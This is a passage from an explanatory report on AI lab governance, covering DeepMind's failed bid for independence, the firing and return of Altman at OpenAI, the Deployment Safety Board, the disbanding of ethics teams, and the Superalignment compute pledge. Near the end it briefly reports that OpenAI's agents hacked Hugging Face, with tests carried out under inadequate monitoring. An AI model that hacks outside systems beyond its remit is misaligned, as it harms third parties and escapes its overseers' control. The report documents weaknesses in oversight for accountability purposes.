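The spokesperson had a point, since a panel built around the NHS might have struggled to judge an app in American hospitals. But that was a reason to add reviewers with wider experience, and Google did not replace the ones it had. Nothing in the panel's terms prevented this, because DeepMind had deliberately set it up without rules. The reviewers therefore had unusual freedom while the company supported them, but no protection when it stopped. The hospitals had more protection because their contracts let them go to court if Google misused their patients' data.

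### Google's refusal in 2021

DeepMind's managers kept looking for ways to reduce Alphabet's control over the rest of the laboratory. Their later options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story by Parmy Olson. There were also plans to fund an exit from Google.

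If DeepMind had become a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British nonprofits, Alphabet would have had no shares to vote, although it could have kept some influence as a member, funder or customer. This would have been a much bigger change than a nine-member board, and Alphabet would have had to agree to it because DeepMind's managers did not own the company. Outside money might have helped them buy the laboratory or start another one, but Alphabet could have refused to sell, and a new laboratory would have started without DeepMind's code or Google's computers.

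Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's spokesperson gave The Verge a milder account, saying that the company had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years and had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. The spokesperson did not say who had ended the talks. Operational autonomy is also compatible with the outcome the Journal described, because a laboratory can choose its own research projects while its parent decides what happens to the results.

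Google had a strong case for keeping control of DeepMind. It had paid for DeepMind's research for seven years, and *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes it as bankrolling the laboratory's large losses. The founders had chosen to sell, and in 2018 they wrote that one reason was to use Google's scale to bring their work to more people. AI had also become central to Google's business. By 2019 Google was using it to suggest replies in Gmail and transcribe speech on its phones. A spin-out would have put an important supplier of that technology outside Google's control.

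Alphabet's executives answer to a board, and the board to shareholders, but a DeepMind controlled by its founders and a few people they trusted might have answered to almost nobody. Good intentions would not have made its safety judgements right. The founders could reply that shareholders can punish a company for losing money but have little reason to stop a profitable release that endangers the public.

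Google's case explains why it refused to let DeepMind go, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave safety decisions to Google's own executives. Google could have kept all the shares and profits and still given an independent body the right to delay a dangerous release. Instead, according to the Journal, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Olson identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board.

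A council of senior executives has some advantages over the earlier bodies. Its members know the company, and their decisions are likely to be carried out because they run much of it. But they also answer for Google's products and profits, and the Columbia investigators wanted to keep that kind of conflict of interest out of decisions on safety waivers.

The Verge pointed out that the Journal's report did not say what had become of the ethics board from the 2014 sale. If the agreement was still in force, Google's executives would review DeepMind's systems until one counted as AGI, and then a different board would take sole control. Someone would have to decide when a system counted as AGI, and the executives would probably see that system first.

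## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of its chief executive, 2018–2023

DeepMind's founders spent seven years asking for a body that could refuse Google, but OpenAI had no parent company. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. When it later needed investors, it created a company controlled by the nonprofit's board. On November 17, 2023, that board dismissed Altman, who was by then chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

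### The OpenAI Charter and the capped-profit company

In April 2018, OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a short list of principles for making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI feared that laboratories close to AGI would race each other and skip safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

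The OpenAI Charter doesn't say who decides whether a rival has good values, whether it is careful enough and how close it is to building AGI. An executive who distrusted a competitor could always conclude that the conditions had not been met. The Charter's promise to help such a rival is also not a contract, so the rival could hardly have sued OpenAI to enforce it.

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could hold stakes. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. He was defending himself against a lawsuit by Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018 and claimed that its leaders had abandoned the charity's mission in order to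 enrich insiders. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and several witnesses testified about the events of 2023.

Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor, putting in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. It also gave OpenAI steep discounts on computing, but it got no vote on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's operating agreement warned investors that the company might never make a profit, and that its duty to the mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter came before any obligation to make one. The Charter therefore had more legal weight than most statements of principles, because investors had accepted an agreement that referred to it.

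On paper, the directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could overrule them. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* lists six directors in November 2023: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a robotics engineer. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining six had not agreed on replacements. Four votes were therefore enough to remove Altman, though they would not have been on a board of nine.

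### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, did much of the work of reviewing individual models, which the nonprofit's directors did not do themselves. Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models in its own products, described the Deployment Safety Board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, dated three weeks before Altman's dismissal (Microsoft, 2023).

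OpenAI and Microsoft set up the joint board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to be reviewed before its first release or a later deployment. Staff at both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and tried to reduce risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators where appropriate. The joint board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of GPT-4 as used in a product.

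Little is public about whether the joint board could bind either company. Microsoft describes what triggered a review and the paperwork involved, but not who sat on the joint board, how it voted or what happened if the two sides disagreed. It also doesn't say whether a company could go ahead after a refusal, or what it would owe the other if it skipped the review. Microsoft says the companies created the process well before any regulation required one, so the joint board's authority must have come from an agreement between them or from their own policies. The public doesn't know which. If it was only a policy, the joint board's right to approve lasted only as long as both companies chose to respect it.

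### The test in India

Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before the joint board had cleared it. The company's public statements about this changed over time.

The first complaints about Sydney, a badly behaved Bing chatbot, appeared in Microsoft's own support forum. A user in India posted one on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). Few people noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing in the West and the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Futurism then asked whether Microsoft had already known about the problems. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement may have been accurate about 2020, but it didn't identify the model Indian users were talking to in November 2022.

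In June 2024, a former OpenAI researcher told The New York Times that Microsoft had run tests in India without the joint board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that OpenAI's leaders did not know about it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from staff below them, or if Microsoft asked for an opinion and then didn't say it was going ahead. Either way, the joint board's process depended on Microsoft telling the others what it was about to do. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

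Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test at the 2026 trial. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have reliably followed safety processes in place before its models became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. The comparison is a fair point against Musk, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft skipped the review.

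### What Altman told the directors

OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for news of the joint board, and two of them have complained about what he told them. In the winter of 2022, he said the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting where, according to Madhyamam, Altman had not mentioned it.

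Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, described another incident under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that this was incorrect. A lawyer asked Murati whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no.

These accounts come from people who had fallen out with Altman or wanted him gone, and the joint board's records are not public. A busy chief executive can also misremember which of three features a committee approved. But the directors had no independent way to check. A rule that the joint board send its decisions straight to the nonprofit's directors would have taken almost no effort to follow and would have exposed each mistake or lie within days.

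### Five days in November

By October 2023, some of Altman's executives were taking complaints about him to the directors. Two said they couldn't trust him and showed the directors screenshots of what they regarded as lying and manipulation, according to Gizmodo's summary of Toner's later account. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. He said in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that most of its screenshots had come from Murati, and that he had kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the problems disappear.

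On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. At noon the next day Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was being dismissed, according to a post by Brockman that Fortune (2023) quoted. The directors had also removed Brockman as chair of the board but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned that evening.

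In its public announcement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

On Saturday an internal memo told employees that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance, the most obvious explanation, but gave no other reason. Investors and Murati, whom the directors had just promoted, pressed for Altman's return. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear asked the directors why they had dismissed Altman and wrote that it was not over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

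Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday OpenAI's employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati's name was at the top, and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, signed too.

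The employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale looked unlikely without Altman, and it went ahead after he returned. The signatures don't show how many people signed for the money. Others liked working for Altman or thought the company was about to collapse, and anyone who expected him to win had a reason not to be among the few who refused.

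Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman agreed to an internal investigation into what had happened.

### Legal power and the means to use it

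The directors reversed their decision themselves because by Tuesday they could see no way to make it work. Nobody overturned it in the legal sense, since no court intervened and Microsoft had no vote.

The outside directors had been short of information long before the vote. They had other jobs and no staff of their own, so most of what they knew about OpenAI came from Altman or from executives willing to risk talking to them. This slowed their efforts to build a case against him. It may also have made the case hard to present, since details could have identified sources who still worked there. An internal auditor of the kind described earlier could have compiled an account that the directors were free to use.

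The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. The directors had spent little time with most employees, and on Friday asked them to accept the removal of a popular leader with one sentence of explanation. Although the board could order the company to stop work, it had no power to make 700 people with other offers stay.

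Microsoft's money made those offers credible. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology, and Nadella said publicly that week that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared. This weakened the directors' position more than an ordinary threat to withdraw funding would have. In a dispute over safety, a nonprofit board's last resort is to let the company fail rather than build something dangerous. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same systems under a board that answered to shareholders.

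Nadella testified in 2026 that he had wanted stability and had not pressed the directors to bring Altman back, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. That may well be true, but a job offer to every employee would have had much the same effect. He also testified that he had been very worried about a mass departure. Any large customer in Microsoft's position would have made plans to protect itself.

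The directors had Murati ready to succeed Altman on Friday, but by Sunday she wanted him back. She had supplied much of the evidence for his dismissal, but they had not made sure that she would defend the decision. They also approached Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, without success about a merger and about whether its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might lead the combined company. A successor who had agreed in advance to explain the dismissal, and an assurance to staff that the share sale would go ahead, might have given the directors a chance. But each extra person they told would have made it more likely that Altman would find out before the vote.

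### The WilmerHale review

The new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, under the supervision of Taylor and Summers. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the report itself.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance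 to respond. According to the firm, they had believed the dismissal would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

Altman's supporters can cite the findings about process and the conclusion that he did not have to be removed, while the former directors can cite the lawyers' acceptance that their stated reason was the real one. The summary includes no finding on whether Altman misled the directors about the Deployment Safety Board, the most important question for a safety body.

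The finding about product safety leaves open a broader safety concern. The directors did not dismiss Altman because a particular model was dangerous, and Shear had said much the same. But directors who can't trust what they hear about safety reviews have a safety problem even if every current product is harmless. WilmerHale's finding about trust is compatible with that concern, but the published summary doesn't have enough detail to show how much the concern contributed to the dismissal.

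Taylor and Summers were hardly neutral supervisors of the review, because they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. When the review ended, the board declared its confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also added three directors, tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and promised a whistleblower hotline. The hotline could help directors get information they lack, depending on who reads the messages. The nonprofit kept formal control of the business in a 2025 restructuring, and Fortune (2025) describes the business as "technically" under the nonprofit's control.

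### Toner and her critics

Toner explained little at first. Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing* reported that in her first interview after the dismissal, in December 2023, she said the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission, but she would not discuss her conversations with Altman. By then, Robison (2023) noted, she had an unflattering reputation online as one of the people who had thrown out a popular chief executive.

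Toner, a former board member, explained the dismissal in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied to them outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned a venture fund called the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He has said that he did not benefit from the fund. Toner also said that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge how well those were working.

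People other than Toner have supported some of this. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. McCauley and Toner wrote in The Economist that several senior leaders had come to the board with "grave concerns", according to BGR. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that three witnesses in one day of the trial, including a former director who had voted for the dismissal, suggested that OpenAI was not living up to its mission. Altman told the same jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

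Altman's supporters have mostly criticised how the directors removed him. They argue that before dismissing the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, a board should investigate and hear his side, and that it should be able to explain its decision afterwards. Nadella testified that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice", because Microsoft, as an investor and close partner, wanted to know what had happened. He asked directors for details, got no meaningful answer and called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever largely agreed about the process, saying in his deposition that the directors had rushed it and were inexperienced.

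Altman's supporters also answered some of the specific complaints. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for months, and that they had found Altman forthcoming in their own dealings with him. On that view, the launch did not need the board's attention, and nobody at OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Toner also had a personal quarrel with Altman. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that criticised the release of ChatGPT for pushing competitors to rush out their own products. Altman complained that the paper harmed the company and tried to get her off the board. The quarrel could have biased her judgement, but Altman's attempt to remove her over a critical paper also gave the other directors a reason to worry about their independence.

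Toner answered criticism of the process by saying that the directors couldn't have warned Altman, because as soon as he suspected anything he would have done everything in his power to undermine them. This is fairly convincing, since he and his allies won back the company in four days even though the directors had moved first. But it only explains the secrecy before the vote. Once Altman knew, surprise was no longer a reason to keep the examples from Nadella, Shear or the staff. The directors may have been protecting their sources or following legal advice, but either would have been a sensible reason to prepare, before the vote, a version they could publish. Toner gave her examples in public six months later, long after the staff had made their choice.

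Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again on the dismissal, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She had earlier told SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the directors were not getting the information they needed to make sure the company did the right thing, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. On Decoder she also said that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and argued for different structures that involve more people.

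OpenAI's structure in 2023 was supposed to give its nonprofit board authority over the company's leaders, but the directors still had to rely on one person for most of what they knew. Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist that companies like OpenAI can't govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments must regulate them. Toner also wants companies to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim. An auditor with access to the Deployment Safety Board's records could have told the directors how many GPT-4 enhancements that board had approved.

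## Ethics and alignment teams without written authority, 2018–2026

Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, who could dismiss the chief executive, most of the ethics and alignment teams that technology companies set up from about 2018 had no power over anyone. Executives hired and funded these teams and took their advice when it suited the company. If the executive behind a team left, lost interest or needed to launch something quickly, the team had no written authority to rely on.

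### Google's council and its Ethical AI team

Google published AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone project. On March 26, 2019, it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who would meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under the principles, such as facial recognition. Google chose all the members, and they could only advise.

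One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees petitioned for her removal because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, gave up his seat. Google had announced no procedure for challenging an appointment. On April 4 it closed the council, which had never met.

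The Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led within Google's research division, lasted longer. In autumn 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues finished a paper on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) discusses the energy these models use, the biases they absorb from their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding.

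Google required researchers to get internal approval before they submitted a paper to a conference or journal. Gebru's team got it within a day. But in November a vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email sharply criticizing Google's treatment of women and minorities. On December 2 Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, partly because of that email. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

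Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks but got one day, and that the authors submitted the paper without waiting for comments. He also thought the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied in a public post that Google did not enforce the two-week rule. They cited an internal analysis in which just under half of all papers reached the approvers with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information, never for the quality of the literature review.

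A company can reasonably check what its employees publish under its name. But if managers enforce a deadline only for papers they dislike, the deadline works as a veto that authors can't predict. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had also begun that year to require researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on "sensitive topics", including face analysis and the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. On at least three occasions, managers had asked authors not to present Google's technology in a negative light.

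Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. The press reported that she had been using a script to search her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out in March anyway, with Mitchell listed under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

Dean had conceded at a staff meeting in February that the sensitive-topics review had been confusing, according to Reuters, and he asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Google promised a smoother and more transparent process by the summer, tested a questionnaire to help authors judge whether a project needed extra review, and put the responsible AI teams under a new head, Marian Croak. Authors would have a better idea of what reviewers wanted, but none of the changes that Reuters reported let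 them appeal to anyone outside the management that had rejected their paper.

### Cuts at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft had two groups working on responsible AI, and it closed the one without a formal mandate. The Office of Responsible AI, which dates from 2019, writes company-wide rules. Product teams must assess the likely effects of their AI systems and report "sensitive uses", such as those that could deny someone a job or a loan, to the office for review. The team that Microsoft closed, Ethics and Society, helped designers and engineers work out what the rules meant for a particular product.

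Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft reduced it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, a month after launching the new Bing. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of an October 2022 meeting in which a vice president, John Montgomery, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't, because the pressure would be the same. He also said the work was moving into the product teams.

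The team had recently warned that an image generator based on OpenAI's technology could harm artists by copying their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. The team had no authority to delay testing, and Platformer reported that Microsoft began testing the tool without blocking the names. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

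The Office of Responsible AI was harder to abolish because other people's procedures depended on it. If Microsoft had closed it, someone else would have had to receive the assessments and rule on the sensitive uses. But this didn't guarantee that Microsoft would follow every safety procedure, and the company tested GPT-4 in India without approval.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of its members to the group building generative AI products and others to the group that runs its computing systems. The Information first reported the change. Meta said that it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI development and that the staff would continue to support this work across the company. Business Insider had earlier reported that layoffs had severely depleted the team, and that it had always had to negotiate at length with other departments before carrying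 out its ideas.

### Interviews with ethics workers

The teams that made headlines may be unusual. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury interviewed 26 practitioners doing similar work at 19 organisations. Many said that their companies acted only after bad publicity or a customer complaint. People often took on the work on top of their regular jobs because they cared about it, and got little credit for it under the usual performance measures.

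Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, which draws on 25 interviews with technology workers. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and they couldn't easily express their results in the numbers managers used to set goals. They had little formal authority, so they depended on colleagues who trusted them. Companies reorganised often, and each time the interviewees lost contacts and knowledge and had to find new colleagues to rely on. Raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

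Practitioners who aren't ethics specialists face the same difficulty. In *It's about Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and other practitioners and interviewed 21. Even those in fairly strong positions often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs or because the company rewarded something else. Widder and colleagues concluded that training people to notice ethical problems does little good if they have no power to fix them.

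The samples are small and made up of volunteers, and people whose advice a company ignored may be keener to talk than those whose advice it followed. The researchers did not interview the executives involved in the disputes. Rakova and her co-authors came from industry or worked closely with it, which gave them access but also a stake in the subject. Still, the same basic complaint appears in all three studies, and Ali and colleagues' finding about reorganisations is particularly relevant to companies that break up an ethics team and claim to be spreading its work.

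### Whether breaking up a team spreads its work

Montgomery and Meta's spokesperson had a respectable argument. A central team can become a place to send awkward questions while engineers elsewhere carry on as before. A specialist who sits with the engineers hears about a feature early, when it is still easy to change, whereas a central team may not hear about it until a week before launch. Distributing the specialists could therefore increase their influence, even if they look weaker on the organisation chart.

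If a company moves 30 specialists from a central team into six product groups, an outsider could ask a year later how many of them still spend most of their time on safety or ethics, and who decides their pay and promotion. The company could show how often they changed or delayed a product, compared with the central team's last year, and explain what happens when one of them disagrees with the head of a product group. If the head decides and nobody else hears about the disagreement, the specialists have lost what independence they had, even though they are closer to the work.

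Microsoft reported that nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI in spring 2023, 129 of them full-time, and more than 400 by the end of that year, over half of them full-time. The total grew after the Ethics and Society team was gone, which suggests that Microsoft had not given up on the subject, but we can't tell from a headcount whether those people changed any launches. Meta did not publish a similar comparison when it broke up its team. Neither company announced that the specialists it moved would have separate funding or a way to appeal a product manager's decisions to someone more senior, as NASA's technical authorities have.

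### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI made a more specific promise to a safety team in July 2023, when it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work of its new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Its goal was to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

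The words "to date" fixed the size of the pledge. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge covered the equivalent of 20,000, even after the company had a million. OpenAI also spread the computing over four years without a timetable, so it could have provided very little in the first year and still claimed to be on course. In the announcement, it didn't say who would allocate the chips or what Leike could do if he didn't get them.

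In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike had just written that his team was "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute. The team no longer existed by then, but the report doesn't strictly prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company had three more years to keep it.

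Sutskever, who had been the team's most powerful supporter, lost his board seat after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done" (Fast Company Middle East, *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his best-known complaint, that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

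OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the members more deeply into its other research, but several left and so couldn't carry their work into other teams. Fortune (2024) names seven more researchers and the co-founder John Schulman among those who had left by late August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team in April, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on long-term AGI risks had gone.

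In August 2024, after US senators asked about the pledge, Altman restated it more broadly, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the senators that the commitment had never been meant for only one team. On that reading, OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway, such as testing a chatbot before release. Nobody outside the company could check the total, and Leike had no contract that would have let him insist on the original wording.

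### Resignation and the exit agreements

A safety researcher who loses an argument with an executive and has nobody to appeal to can accept the decision or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation and complaining to it, and he thought complaints carry more weight when the person could credibly leave. Someone who resigns and publicly explains why does both. The company loses a skilled employee, while customers, regulators and the remaining staff learn about a dispute they might otherwise never have heard about.

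From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees, including researchers, to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He described the terms to Kelsey Piper of Vox, who published them the day Leike explained his resignation. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. Within days the company released most former employees from the agreement and promised to leave their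 equity alone.

No one can say how many warnings the agreements prevented. People who had signed couldn't disclose that they had, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were silent because of the agreements or because they were satisfied. The public record of OpenAI's first years as a company that could grant shares is therefore distorted, and complaints may have increased after May 2024 partly because people were free to make them.

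In June 2024, before laws to protect AI whistleblowers were passed, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for ways to raise concerns without resigning. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called for an end to agreements that forbid criticism of companies over risks, and for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The employees also wanted companies to let staff go public when no such channel existed.

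### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and the merger with research

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world could cope with AGI. Miles Brundage, who led it, left in October 2024. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he wanted to publish without a company's constraints. OpenAI split up his team and moved its economists under a new chief economist. Rosie Campbell, who later testified about Microsoft's test in India, had worked for Brundage and left within weeks of him. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she was troubled by how the company's culture had changed after so many important people had left, and thought she could do more good from outside.

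OpenAI started a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. The team had six or seven people when OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. Achiam became "chief futurist" and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company, which could well be accurate. Losing a team that explains the mission matters less than losing one that tests models, and there is no public evidence that this team ever tried to stop anything.

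The reorganisation of July 2026 affected many more people. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, says that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in under two years.

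Having one boss for both groups could help safety staff see a training run earlier and change it, but the same executive then hears their objections and is responsible for the research those objections would delay. A related conflict arose that summer, after OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, says he argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. Glaese had a legitimate secret to protect from the investigators, but was also the head of the safety staff's department.

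Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times. Twenty Democratic members of Congress cited the newspaper in a letter described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If the account is right, they overruled the employees to keep to a schedule. Under the 48-hour rule from the earlier launch example, extended to cover internal tests, the directors would have received the warning in writing.

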